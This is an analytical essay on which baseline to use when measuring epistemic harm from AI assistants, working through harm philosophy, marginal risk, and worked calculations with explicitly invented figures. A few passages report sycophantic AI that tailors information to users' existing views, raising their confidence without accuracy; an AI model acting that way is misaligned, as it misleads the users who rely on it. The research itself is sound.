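# Choosing the right baseline when measuring epistemic harm from AI assistants

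## The possible baselines and the question each one answers

Epistemic harm is a worsening of a person's beliefs, confidence or ability to judge. An AI assistant, meaning a conversational system built on a large language model that people ask for information or advice, can cause it most simply by giving a wrong answer that the user believes. A web page, a doctor, a newspaper or a relative can do the same. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models often replace search, and that people have to rely on what others tell them because nobody has the time or ability to master every subject. A complaint that assistants make people believe false things therefore usually implies a comparison. The baseline is the situation against which someone compares the use of an assistant before claiming harm or benefit.

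Suppose Dana takes simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, and asks an assistant whether she can drink grapefruit juice with it. The assistant wrongly says the juice makes no difference, and she believes it. Grapefruit raises the level of the drug in the blood, which increases the risk of muscle damage. If Dana had used a search engine instead, the top result would have been an old health page with the same mistake, and she would have believed that too. Did the assistant harm her?

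Two people can agree on every fact in this story and still disagree about whether the assistant harmed Dana. One says it did, because she now holds a dangerous false belief that she got from the assistant. The other says the assistant changed nothing, because she would hold the same belief anyway. They are using different baselines, probably without noticing.

Credulity is readiness to accept wrong answers. It is measured by the wrong-answer acceptance rate, which is the share of the wrong answers a person receives that the person believes. Overtrust is accepting a source's answers more readily than its reliability warrants. A person can believe a wrong answer without overtrusting its source. If the assistant is right on 95 of 100 such drug questions and Dana is about 95 percent sure of what it tells her, she does not overtrust it, even though she is wrong about the juice. Now suppose that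 Dana firmly believes whatever she reads first, wherever she reads it. Her overtrust is then displaced trust, because she already overtrusted the search page and has only transferred that trust to the assistant. Added credulity would be acceptance of wrong answers beyond what her former sources would have produced.

To tell displaced trust from added credulity, we need to know the counterfactual, which is what the same person would have done and believed if the assistant had not been available. Nobody can observe this for Dana, because she did ask the assistant. Researchers instead recruit, say, a thousand people with questions like hers and let chance decide who uses the assistant and who goes without it (the control group). This is called random assignment, and it should make the groups alike on average in age, schooling, gullibility and everything else. If clearly more of the assistant's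 users then end up with false beliefs, the assistant is the likely cause. The result is an average, so Dana may be an exception to it.

Even with random assignment, researchers must decide what the control group gets, and careful statistics can't fix a poor choice afterwards. Giving the control group nothing, a search engine, or a pharmacist on the phone creates three different experiments. Similarly, a drug trial can compare a new drug with a placebo or with the drug doctors already prescribe.

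### Eight baselines

| Baseline | Question | Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| No source at all | Do people end up with better beliefs for having asked the assistant than for not asking anyone? | Worse in belief, since she would have had no view. Perhaps no different at breakfast, if she drank juice already. |
| Web search | Does the assistant mislead people more than a search engine does on the same question? | No difference. |
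| The user's usual mix of sources | What did the arrival of the assistant change for this person? | Depends on how often she would have searched, asked a pharmacist or let the matter drop. |
| A human adviser | Can the assistant stand in for a professional? | Worse, if the pharmacist would have caught the error. |
| The best source available | How much did the user lose by not going to the best source within reach? | Worse: the leaflet in the box carries the warning. |
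| A better-designed assistant | Could the developer have prevented the error, or the user's acceptance of it? | Worse, if a version that looked up the leaflet would have got it right. |
| The user's own past performance | Is the user getting worse at judging answers? | One question cannot show it. Her checking habits before and after a year of use might. |
| Ideally calibrated trust | Does the user believe the assistant as firmly as its record warrants? | No overtrust if it is right 95 times in 100 and she is 95 percent sure. Overtrust if it is right 70 times in 100. |

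The same wrong answer can count as harmful, harmless or undetermined, depending on which row's baseline is used, so a partisan can easily pick the one that suits their case. An assistant that is right most of the time will look very good compared with no source at all on any question where unaided people guess. Nearly everything looks bad compared with the best source available, including most doctors when they are busy. Neither result is dishonest, but it is incomplete if quoted without its baseline.

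Researchers can build most of these comparisons into an experiment by giving the control group whatever the assistant is being compared with, but past performance and ideally calibrated trust need other methods. For past performance, researchers have to measure the same people twice. People change over a year for many reasons, so the study also needs a group that spent the year without the assistant. Cognitive deskilling, which Marchal and colleagues name among the risks of poorly aligned systems, is a harm that appears only over time. Ideally calibrated trust has no control group because nobody has such trust. Researchers instead calculate it from the source's error rate (the share of its answers that are wrong on a stated set of questions) and then check how far real users' confidence departs from it.

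Web search is a less definite baseline than it seems. "Compared with search" can mean compared with a list of links or with a page that puts an AI summary above the links, and the user may read only the summary. The usual mix is the only baseline that matches the counterfactual defined above, so only it can separate added credulity from displaced trust. Using it takes a lot of work, because researchers have to find out what people would really have done, and the answer changes as habits change.

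### What counts as harm

Philosophers have argued for decades about what it means to harm someone, including which comparison is right. Their accounts matter here because each includes a baseline.

*Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* (Hanna 2015) sets out the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person does better in the nearest possible world without the event, meaning the one most similar to the actual world, than in the actual world. Joel Feinberg defended an influential version in the 1980s. In 2012 Ben Bradley listed the account's advantages at some length but rejected it. *Harm* (Rabenberg 2015) adds a useful amendment. A drug that cures a paralysed left hand and paralyses the right little finger leaves the patient better off overall but still does some harm, so the definition should read "worse off in some respect".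 Likewise, an assistant that corrects nine of a user's mistakes and introduces a new one leaves the user better off overall but still does some harm.

The temporal account, which Rabenberg calls the historical view, uses the past as its baseline, so a person suffers harm when some component of their well-being drops below its earlier level. On the non-comparative account, which uses neither kind of baseline, to suffer harm is to be in a bad state. Seana Shiffrin understands a bad state as one that clashes severely with the person's will. Rabenberg also considers a broader version, close to a view of Elizabeth Harman's. One could specify it by setting a threshold of acceptability for each component of well-being. Anyone below a threshold would be in a bad state, however they got there.

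Dana had no opinion about grapefruit yesterday and has a false one today, so this is a harm on the temporal account. It is also a harm on the non-comparative account, because a false belief about one's own medicine is a bad state under most thresholds. It is not a harm on the counterfactual account, because Dana would otherwise have got the same false belief from the old health page.

The non-comparative and temporal accounts have problems of their own. Rabenberg's counterexample to the non-comparative account is a genius whom a brain injury reduces to average intelligence. The genius is not in a bad state but has plainly suffered harm. A radiologist whose skill at reading scans declines from superb to good after years of letting software look first would be a similar case. The non-comparative account can also count a benefit as a harm. Someone who comes to an assistant with ten false beliefs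 about diabetes and leaves with five is still badly informed, but it would be odd to call the conversation harmful. The temporal account fails when someone is kept from gaining something. A student who would have learned to read scans, but relies on an assistant and never does, has not dropped below any earlier level. Matthew Hanser's 2008 event-based account, as Rabenberg reports it, does cover this student. It treats harm first as the loss of some quantity of a basic good, such as vision or intelligence, and counts being kept from gaining such a good as a further, derivative harm.

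Much of the counterfactual account's appeal is that it handles all three of these people correctly. Experiments with control groups are also well suited to testing it. But applying it requires care in working out what happens in the nearest world. Hanna imagines Batman considering whether to give Robin the Batmobile and deciding against it. If Batman had not made that decision, Robin would not necessarily have got the car, because Batman might never have thought of giving it to him. Similarly, without the assistant, Dana would not necessarily have opened a search engine, because she might never have bothered to ask. The story above stipulated that she would have used the search page, but what real users would have done is a question of fact.

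### The preemption problem

Cases like Dana's have given the counterfactual account more trouble than any other. In Bradley's example, which Hanna quotes, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack left him no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual account it did no harm, which sounds absurd. In Rabenberg's version, Jim breaks a man's arm just when Joe would otherwise have torn it off, and the account seems to imply that Jim benefited the man. Similarly, if the old health page had recommended grapefruit juice as a way to boost the drug, the assistant's milder falsehood would count as a benefit to Dana.

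Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* collects philosophers' reactions to this problem, including Neil Feit's description of the results as "disastrous" and Bradley's advice to stop using the notion of harm in moral theory. The main rival is a causal account, on which an event harms someone by causing a bad state. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that probably neither account is true.

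One reply keeps the comparison but distinguishes two kinds of harm. Hanna adopts it, with a qualification, from Justin Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). Life-saving surgery is harmful *pro tanto* ("to that extent") because it is invasive, but it is beneficial overall. The heart attack was likewise harmful pro tanto but not overall. This makes some sense, because if Batman knew he was about to die either way, he would have little reason to care which way, pain aside. But part of the pro tanto harm of a death is the years it takes away, and the heart attack took none away by itself. To address this, Hanna borrows Feit's idea of plural harm, which is that several events can harm someone together even if none of them makes a difference alone, as when two bullets hit a person at once and each would have killed. The assistant's answer and the health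 page form such a group. If Dana had seen neither, she would have no false belief, so the answer is harmful as a member of that group.

Other replies change the comparison. In their test case, from Alastair Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight, enrolled in anger management, chokes a philosopher whom he would otherwise have dismembered. Hanna proposes comparing a free act with a world in which the agent performs no act of that type. The type depends on the agent's most basic intention, which in Knight's case is to hurt the philosopher. Immerman objects with a case in which a deluded Knight, had he not meant to hurt the man, would have clobbered him with a baseball bat to improve his character. Immerman proposes a simpler comparison, on which an agent does harm by leaving someone worse off than if the agent had done nothing at all.

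Both proposals give the right verdict on Knight but don't help much with Dana's case. Knight himself would have done the worse thing, whereas Dana would have got the falsehood from somebody else. If the assistant had returned a blank screen, she would have gone to the search engine and read it there. Hanna accepts that when one agent's act preempts another's, the verdict is the same as for the heart attack. (Immerman discusses harms involving several agents separately.) A principle that Hanser considered but rejected would cover Dana's case. It compares the actual world with one in which neither the event nor any relevantly similar event occurs. Hanser doubted that anyone could sort events into similar and dissimilar without already relying on a theory of harm. The sorting looks easier for false claims than for injuries in general, since any event in which a source gives Dana this falsehood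 counts as similar.

In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme traces the whole difficulty to judging every act by one criterion. Thieme argues that situations raise practical questions, and that only some alternatives are relevant to them. Norcross had earlier held that the context of the conversation determines which alternative an act is compared with, and had conceded that harm could then no longer play a fundamental role in ethics. Moral philosophers may find that hard to accept, but it is not a problem for someone measuring the effects of assistants, because a measurement needs a stated question anyway.

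So the counterfactual account can define what the assistant changed, as long as readers don't take "no change" to mean "no harm anywhere". Dana is misinformed about her medicine. The assistant made no difference to that because of the old health page, but its answer is still wrong.

### Marginal risk

People who assess the dangers of AI systems use a concept related to the counterfactual account called marginal risk, which is the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a six-step procedure for applying it to models whose weights anyone can download. The analyst first identifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without the models, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how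 easy it is to defend against, and states the assumptions. Their standard example is a model that gives out biological information also available on Wikipedia. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quantify the same sequence, estimating a baseline with little or no use of AI before they estimate what AI adds. They intend the method to cover harmful manipulation but not diffuse harms that cascade over time, which might well include a slow decline in people's judgement.

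Estimating the existing risk first is a good habit, and much commentary on gullible chatbot users would benefit from it, but it cannot show that the total risk is acceptable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 of every 100 people who take a drug question to a search engine come away with a dangerous false belief, compared with 9 of every 100 who ask an assistant. The assistant's marginal risk is negative, but 9 in 100 of its users are still wrong about their medicine in a way that could injure them. Whether that is tolerable depends on a standard that the comparison does not provide. Older industries have such standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and a British nuclear rule that a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year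 is unacceptable. European transport regulation uses a comparative rule, that a new system be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. That rule works tolerably well where existing systems are already safe, but medical information on the web is a less reassuring benchmark.

The number of users also matters. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine the argument that a company may relax its safeguards once a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones, because keeping them no longer makes the world safer. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 mention rivals' models in them. They point out that the argument fails for bad health advice, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed, and a second assistant with weak safeguards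 exposes more people.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already on the market. The market baseline can drift as riskier models are released, so each new model can seem to add little risk while the total increase becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a fixed historical standard is consistent and clear but could handicap development.

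A reader's comment under the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives a numerical example of preemption. It imagines three developers, each 80 percent likely to build a system able to kill everyone and each 10 percent likely to have made it safe by then. The chance of disaster is about 89 percent with all three developers and about 86 percent with two, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds less than three points. Courts have heard the same excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause the cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some jurisdictions still hold all of them liable.

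### Who needs which baseline

Dana has to decide where to ask her next question. She needs to know how the assistant compares with the other sources she can reach at that hour, including the leaflet in the drawer, and how much confidence to place in its answers. The average effect of assistants on the nation's beliefs doesn't help her with either.

A developer can change little besides the assistant, so the relevant baseline for its decisions is a better-designed assistant. A developer could truthfully say that its assistant is no worse than search and still be excusing an error that checking the leaflet would have prevented. Comparing the assistant with its previous version helps catch a decline, provided someone also keeps the older records, because each in a series of small declines can pass that comparison. Comparison with competitors is the weakest option. Williams and colleagues remark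 that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers.

A regulator needs two figures. The first is the change assistants have caused across the population, measured against people's usual mix of sources, because people will turn to that mix if a rule makes the assistant refuse. The second is the absolute number of people left with dangerous beliefs, compared with a limit. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend using both kinds of yardstick together: comparison with suitable base cases to judge whether an increase is minimal or substantial, and thresholds for what is intolerable whatever the benefit. Misinformation is one of their three case studies. The two figures are still not enough to decide what to permit. Kapoor and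 colleagues say their own framework offers no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and leaves out what society loses when a model stays unreleased. In Dana's case, a ban on drug questions would send her back to the old health page, which a rule covering only assistants would not change.

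## Calculating credulity, accuracy and false belief separately

Dana held a false belief about grapefruit juice only because the assistant gave her a wrong answer and she accepted it. Whether assistants leave people with more false beliefs than search does depends on how often each of these happens, and one can become more common as the other becomes less common.

For any source, let q be its error rate, f the wrong-answer acceptance rate, and h the share of its right answers that people accept. One question put to that source then produces, on average:

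- false beliefs: q × f
- true beliefs: (1 − q) × h

On the remaining questions the person comes away with no belief from the source, because she rejected the answer or suspended judgement. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Search | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (q) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers (f) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Acceptance of right answers (h) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
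| False beliefs per 100 questions | 12.5 | 8 |
| True beliefs per 100 questions | 60 | 85.5 |
| No belief, per 100 questions | 27.5 | 6.5 |

A person who switches from this search engine to this assistant becomes more credulous by 30 percentage points but ends up with 4.5 fewer false beliefs per 100 questions. Both figures are accurate, so a critic of the assistant can cite the rise in credulity while its manufacturer cites the drop in false beliefs.

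### Splitting the change

How much of the fall of 4.5 false beliefs is attributed to accuracy, and how much credulity offsets, depends on which change is counted first, and neither order is more correct. If the error rate drops first, while people still accept half of all errors, the drop removes 7.5 false beliefs and the later rise in credulity adds back 3. If credulity rises first, it adds 7.5 and the drop in errors then removes 12.

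The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa dealt with the same problem in 1955, for death rates. One town can have more deaths than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. As Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, explain, her method multiplies the difference in each component by the simple average of the other. Here the average acceptance rate is 0.65 and the average error rate is 0.175:

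- accuracy: (0.10 − 0.25) × 0.65 = −0.0975, or 9.75 fewer false beliefs per 100 questions
- credulity: (0.80 − 0.50) × 0.175 = +0.0525, or 5.25 more

The two add up to −4.5, as they should. Kitagawa also had a three-part version with a separate interaction term. With search as the starting point, it gives −7.5 for accuracy, +7.5 for credulity and −4.5 for the interaction. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is hard to explain.

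The assistant's break-even error rate, at which it would produce as many false beliefs as search, is about 15.6 percent (search's 0.125 false beliefs per question divided by the assistant's acceptance rate of 0.80). At any error rate between that and search's 25 percent, the assistant would be more accurate than search but leave people with more false beliefs. If it were wrong 20 percent of the time, for example, it would produce 16 false beliefs per 100 questions, compared with 12.5 for search. A company that advertises only a lower error rate than search therefore hasn't shown that its users are better informed.

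This calculation holds f fixed while q changes, but in real people f may change too. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports experiments in which participants saw news feeds made up mostly of true or mostly of false headlines. Participants made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type was rarer. If assistants have the same effect, people will catch a smaller share of the errors as errors become rarer. But acceptance can't exceed 100 percent, so if users already accept 80 percent of errors, credulity can grow by at most a quarter. Any cut in the error rate of more than a fifth must then reduce false beliefs, however trusting people become.

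### Adding the other sources and the extra questions

Search is only one of the sources that an assistant displaces. To measure against the user's usual mix, let w be the share of questions that would have gone to each other source:

net change = (q × f for the assistant) − Σ (w × q × f) over the other sources

Suppose, again using invented shares, that of 100 questions people now ask the assistant, they would have searched for answers to 50, asked a professional 20, and not asked the other 30 at all. Suppose also that the professional is wrong 5 percent of the time and that people accept 80 percent of those errors. Search would have produced 6.25 false beliefs and the professional 0.8. If the unasked questions would have produced none, the total is 7.05. Against this baseline, the assistant's 8 false beliefs are an increase of 0.95 instead of a decrease of 4.5, even though the assistant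 has not changed. The break-even error rate falls to about 8.8 percent.

The comparison depends a good deal on the assumption about unasked questions. If people who ask nobody act on a hunch, and the hunch is wrong 30% of the time, those questions contribute 9 false beliefs and the old mix is far worse than the assistant. A study therefore has to measure what people believe when they don't ask.

Credulity towards the mix needs its own average, weighted by the number of wrong answers each source supplies, because only wrong answers test credulity. The old mix supplied 13.5 wrong answers per 100 questions (12.5 from search and 1 from the professional), and people believed 7.05 of them, or 52 percent. Added credulity is therefore 28 points. On this baseline, Kitagawa's split gives −2.3 from accuracy and +3.3 from credulity, so credulity has the larger effect.

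Convenience can turn a reduction in false beliefs into an increase even if the assistant displaces only search. Someone who asked a search engine 100 questions came away with 12.5 false beliefs. If the assistant is so easy to use that the same person now asks it 180, the total is 14.4. Above 156 questions, the person ends up with more false beliefs than with search. The extra 80 questions previously went unasked, so an analyst who has already counted them in the mix must not count them again. The person also gains about 94 true beliefs, so it is odd to describe the extra questions simply as harm.

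### Discernment and the acceptance threshold

A high f means people are credulous, but it doesn't explain why. They might accept wrong answers because they can't tell them from right ones, or because they accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates these explanations. Suppose each answer seems more or less credible to Dana. Right answers seem more credible on average, but some sound odd and some wrong ones sound fine. She accepts any answer whose apparent credibility is above her threshold.

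Discernment, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make, in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, c, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between those averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that in the present notation become:

- d′ = z(h) − z(f)
- c = −½ × (z(h) + z(f))

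The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. A d′ of zero means that the person can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means that she accepts answers readily, and a positive c means that she tends to reject them. Separating d′ from c helped explain why radiologists in the 1940s sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, since some had looser thresholds than others.

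In the invented example, search users have a d′ of 0.84 and a c of −0.42, while assistant users have a d′ of 0.80 and a c of −1.24. The assistant users tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as the search users do, but they accept more of both. If they accepted only 85 percent of the assistant's right answers, their d′ would drop to 0.19, which means they would have almost no ability to tell the difference. They accept 80 percent of wrong answers in both cases, so a researcher who showed people only wrong answers could not distinguish the two.

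Researchers studying fake news ran into this problem earlier. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that a person who distrusts all news looks resistant to misinformation in a study that contains only false headlines. The paper reanalyses seven studies and finds interventions that lowered belief in true headlines as much as in false ones. A warning label on an assistant could have the same effect. If a label brought f in the example back to 0.50 without improving discernment, h would fall to about 0.79. Per 100 questions, the label would remove 3 false beliefs and more than 14 true ones.

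Researchers don't agree on how to measure discernment, and the choice can change the finding. Guay and colleagues recommend discernment as the main outcome and say that past work typically measures it by subtracting the average rating of false items from that of true ones. When the difference is calculated from acceptance rates, it halves in the example, from 30 points to 15, while d′ barely changes. Stanislaw and Todorov list the simple difference among the measures that mix discernment with threshold. But d′ avoids that problem only if the impressions follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, which confidence ratings can test but yes-or-no judgements can't. It seems safest to publish h and f alongside either measure.

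A smaller problem arises when people accept every right answer, because z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of answers accepted and 1 to the number shown, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) also identifies myside bias, the tendency to accept claims that agree with one's own views, as a third cause of believing falsehoods. This bias matters for assistants that flatter their users, because their errors will tend to agree with what the user already believes.

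### Comparing like errors with like

An acceptance rate depends on how subtle the errors are as well as how gullible people are. Suppose half of the search engine's errors are absurd, and people accept 20 percent of them, while the other half are subtle, and people accept 80 percent. The overall rate is 50 percent. If all the assistant's errors are subtle, equally gullible users will accept 80 percent of them. The subtler errors would then account for the entire 30-point rise in measured credulity in the opening example.

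Three papers give reason to expect something like this. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors in chatbots' answers as the answers became more plausible and fluent. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that language models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) modelled how often people answered correctly after a chatbot had given them a wrong answer. Results varied much more between questions than between participants (a variance of 3.46 against 1.04), which the paper attributes to one especially hard question. Some acceptance rates are based on so few questions that a single well-chosen error can change the result.

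Researchers can fix this by matching the errors. They can show one group the grapefruit falsehood on a web page and another group the same falsehood, word for word, in a chat window. Any difference in acceptance then comes from the source. But matching also removes the fluency that assistants add, so a full study would vary the wording separately. Researchers don't need to match errors when counting false beliefs. If the assistant's errors are subtler than the search engine's, its users fall for more of them, and q × f should include that.

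What people believed beforehand also affects the comparison, because some of those who "accept" a wrong answer already believed it. If 30 of every 100 people thought grapefruit juice was harmless before they asked, and 80 think so afterwards, the assistant persuaded at most 50 of the other 70. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes measures that account for this by using the answer each user gave before seeing the advice, such as how often people who started with the right answer kept it after receiving wrong advice.

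Rates from such experiments can differ greatly from the invented ones above. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement, people adopted its answer in 34 percent of cases if it was right and in about 20 percent if it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, so these people were sceptical. However, unlike Dana, they had just committed themselves to a different answer.

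### What the sum leaves out

The sum counts a mistake about a film's release date and a mistake about a drug as one false belief each. In the opening example, the assistant's advantage disappears if the false beliefs it causes do on average 1.56 times as much damage as those from search. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier use a model of the same form for news in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022). They acknowledge that it ignores severity, but argue that for every damaging falsehood there could be a true claim that counters it, and that accepting the true claim would do as much good as accepting the falsehood does harm. This works for Dana, who drinks the juice whether she accepts a false reassurance or rejects a true warning. It works less well for someone whom an assistant persuades to take a dangerous supplement, because he would have taken nothing without advice.

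Confidence is missing as well. Dana might think the juice is probably fine, or she might be certain, and she is likely to read the leaflet only in the first case. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) argues that recording acceptance as yes or no misses the direction and size of changes in belief. An assistant can do harm without changing any yes to a no. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that when an AI system chose information to fit users' hypotheses, they grew more confident but got no closer to the truth.

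Averages also don't show whether people are wrong about the same things. If three friends look up the same yes-or-no question on different web pages with independent errors, the chance that at least two of them end up with the false belief is about 4.3 percent at the invented rates for search. If all three ask the assistant and get the same answer, that chance is about 9 percent, even though each friend alone is less likely to be wrong than with search. The example exaggerates the difference because real web pages copy one another, but shared errors still matter because a society corrects many of its mistakes when somebody nearby knows better.

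Switching to another company's assistant may not help much, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions, while the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro found no sign of the models' influence in the forecasts of a skilled online community, but the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

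Finally, people can withhold judgement. In the invented example, they form no belief on 27.5 questions in 100 with the search engine, and on only 6.5 with the assistant. Most of the difference is a gain, because they form true beliefs instead. But people who form a false belief see no reason to ask a pharmacist, which they could still do if they knew that they didn't know the answer. If the assistant also withholds judgement by declining some questions, the analyst should multiply q × f by the share it answers and find out where people take the rest.

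### False beliefs or credulity

The case for measuring epistemic harm by false beliefs rather than credulity is that people act on what they believe, and that it is sensible to accept answers readily from a reliable source. A user who accepted everything from a source that was never wrong would get no false beliefs from it. Berger and colleagues' data include a more realistic case. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time, close to chance, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. Despite their poor discernment, they would have done better by taking more of its advice.

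Counting only false beliefs would be too narrow. Acerbi and colleagues use a score that subtracts accepted falsehoods from accepted truths. They assume that 5 percent of news is misinformation and that people accept 60 percent of reliable news and 30 percent of misinformation. They report that getting people to reject all misinformation would improve the score only as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point. Their assumptions imply about 1.6 points, which is still tiny. By the same reasoning, a campaign to make people more suspicious of a mostly accurate assistant could easily do more harm than good.

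Those who would count credulity itself can reply that q depends on the assistant and can change overnight, while users keep their habit of accepting its answers. If the invented assistant's error rate doubled after a bad update, its users would have 16 false beliefs per 100 questions, 8 more than before. The same ten-point rise in the search engine's error rate would give its users 5 more. Anyone who wanted to deceive the public through an assistant would exploit the same readiness to believe.

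This argument would be weaker if people quickly noticed when an assistant became unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives mixed evidence on this. Language models were very effective at persuading participants of false answers to science questions. When participants had outside feedback, a bad record made the models less persuasive, but the study suggests that fluent arguments may still distract people from that record. Dana gets no outside feedback showing that the answer about grapefruit was wrong.

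A theoretical paper, *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), complicates both positions. In one of its examples, a decision-maker who would have paid for diagnostic tests gets AI advice and stops testing. Her decisions become about 17.6 percent less valuable, but she is better off overall because she saves the cost of the tests. Counting beliefs would show only the loss, and counting credulity might show a bad habit, even though she made a reasonable trade. The result depends on the cost of information, and the paper also constructs a case, with a different cost function, in which the advice makes her decisions less valuable and leaves her worse off overall.

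To judge whether assistants have left people worse informed, it seems right to count both true and false beliefs. Credulity is better understood as a measure of exposure, like a bank's borrowing, which does no damage in a good year but determines how large the losses are in a bad one. How to weigh a false belief against a true one is a value judgement. Guay and colleagues want researchers to state that weight before they run the experiment, and they accept that a study may legitimately aim only to reduce false beliefs. If researchers also publish q, f and h, readers who prefer other weights can redo the calculation.

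## What users would have consulted instead

The invented mix of sources was enough to turn the assistant's reduction in false beliefs into an increase. A real study therefore needs real figures for the share of questions that the assistant's users would otherwise have taken to search, experts, media, friends or nobody.

### The diversion ratio

Economists estimate something similar when two companies want to merge. If two cereal makers merge, they can raise the price of one brand more safely when many of the customers who leave it will buy the other. The US Department of Justice therefore looks at the diversion ratio, which is the fraction of a product's lost sales that would go to a particular rival. If a cereal loses 100 sales after a price rise and 30 of them go to one rival, the diversion ratio to that rival is 0.3.

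For an assistant, questions take the place of sales:

diversion ratio to a source = questions that would go to that source without the assistant ÷ questions people now put to the assistant

These ratios are the weights w in the earlier sum. They add up to 1 if "nobody" counts as a source and each question has a single fallback.

An analyst can ask what users consulted before an assistant arrived or what they would consult if it disappeared today, and the answers may differ. Someone who relied on medical reference books but threw them out after starting to use an assistant can't go back to them. The share of users who would turn to each alternative also depends on how much of the assistant is taken away. A small price rise drives away only customers who were nearly indifferent to a product, while withdrawing it also affects loyal ones. Similarly, a daily cap on free questions might divert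 mostly idle questions, while a ban would also divert questions that people had nobody else to ask.

*The Role of Diversion Ratios and Surveys in Horizontal Mergers* (Mortimer, 2022) argues that merger authorities should measure substitution directly, with surveys, econometrics or both. Researchers can use the same methods to measure what people would consult instead of an AI assistant, and they can also study what happens when people lose access to one.

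### Asking people

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results alongside a randomised trial. In the previous four weeks, 54 percent had got political information from television, 36 percent from social media, 33 percent from websites, 29 percent from internet search, 28 percent from radio, 27 percent from newspapers and 9 percent from AI chatbots.

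These figures add up to 216 percent because people use several sources. They count people, whereas the source mix counts questions, so someone who watched the news every night and asked a chatbot one question counts once under television and once under chatbots. The figures also don't show where that person would otherwise have taken the question. Television was the most common source, but a viewer can't ask it how a local candidate voted on housing. Without chatbots, people would probably take more of their chatbot questions to search than to television, even though only about half as many people named search as a source.

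The survey's results also depend on how its questions are worded. When the institute asked the 1,024 chatbot users in the sample what they used chatbots for, 32 percent chose current affairs or political issues. They made up 13 percent of the whole sample, compared with the 9 percent who named chatbots when asked about their sources.

The survey also predates web search in ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in October 2024. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) cite a November 2026 statement by OpenAI that ChatGPT's search volume, counting only requests that trigger a web search, had reached a fifth of Google's. The 9 percent is therefore best read as a 2024 figure, and today's is probably much higher.

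A survey could get closer to the diversion ratio by picking one of a person's recent questions at random and asking what they would have done if the assistant had been down. But people tend to give sensible answers to hypothetical questions. A user might say she would have called the pharmacist when she would really have clicked on the first search result. Such answers make the displaced sources look more reliable than they were, and so exaggerate the assistant's harm.

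### Browsing logs

Browsing logs record what people did, so they avoid faulty memory and wishful answers. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 American households that let a research company record their desktop browsing in 2022 and 2023. They compared households that had started using a language model with households that started later. From about 20 weeks after adoption, adopters used search engines over 20 percent less. Searches for information fell, but searches for a single brand name, which people use to reach a site they already know, did not.

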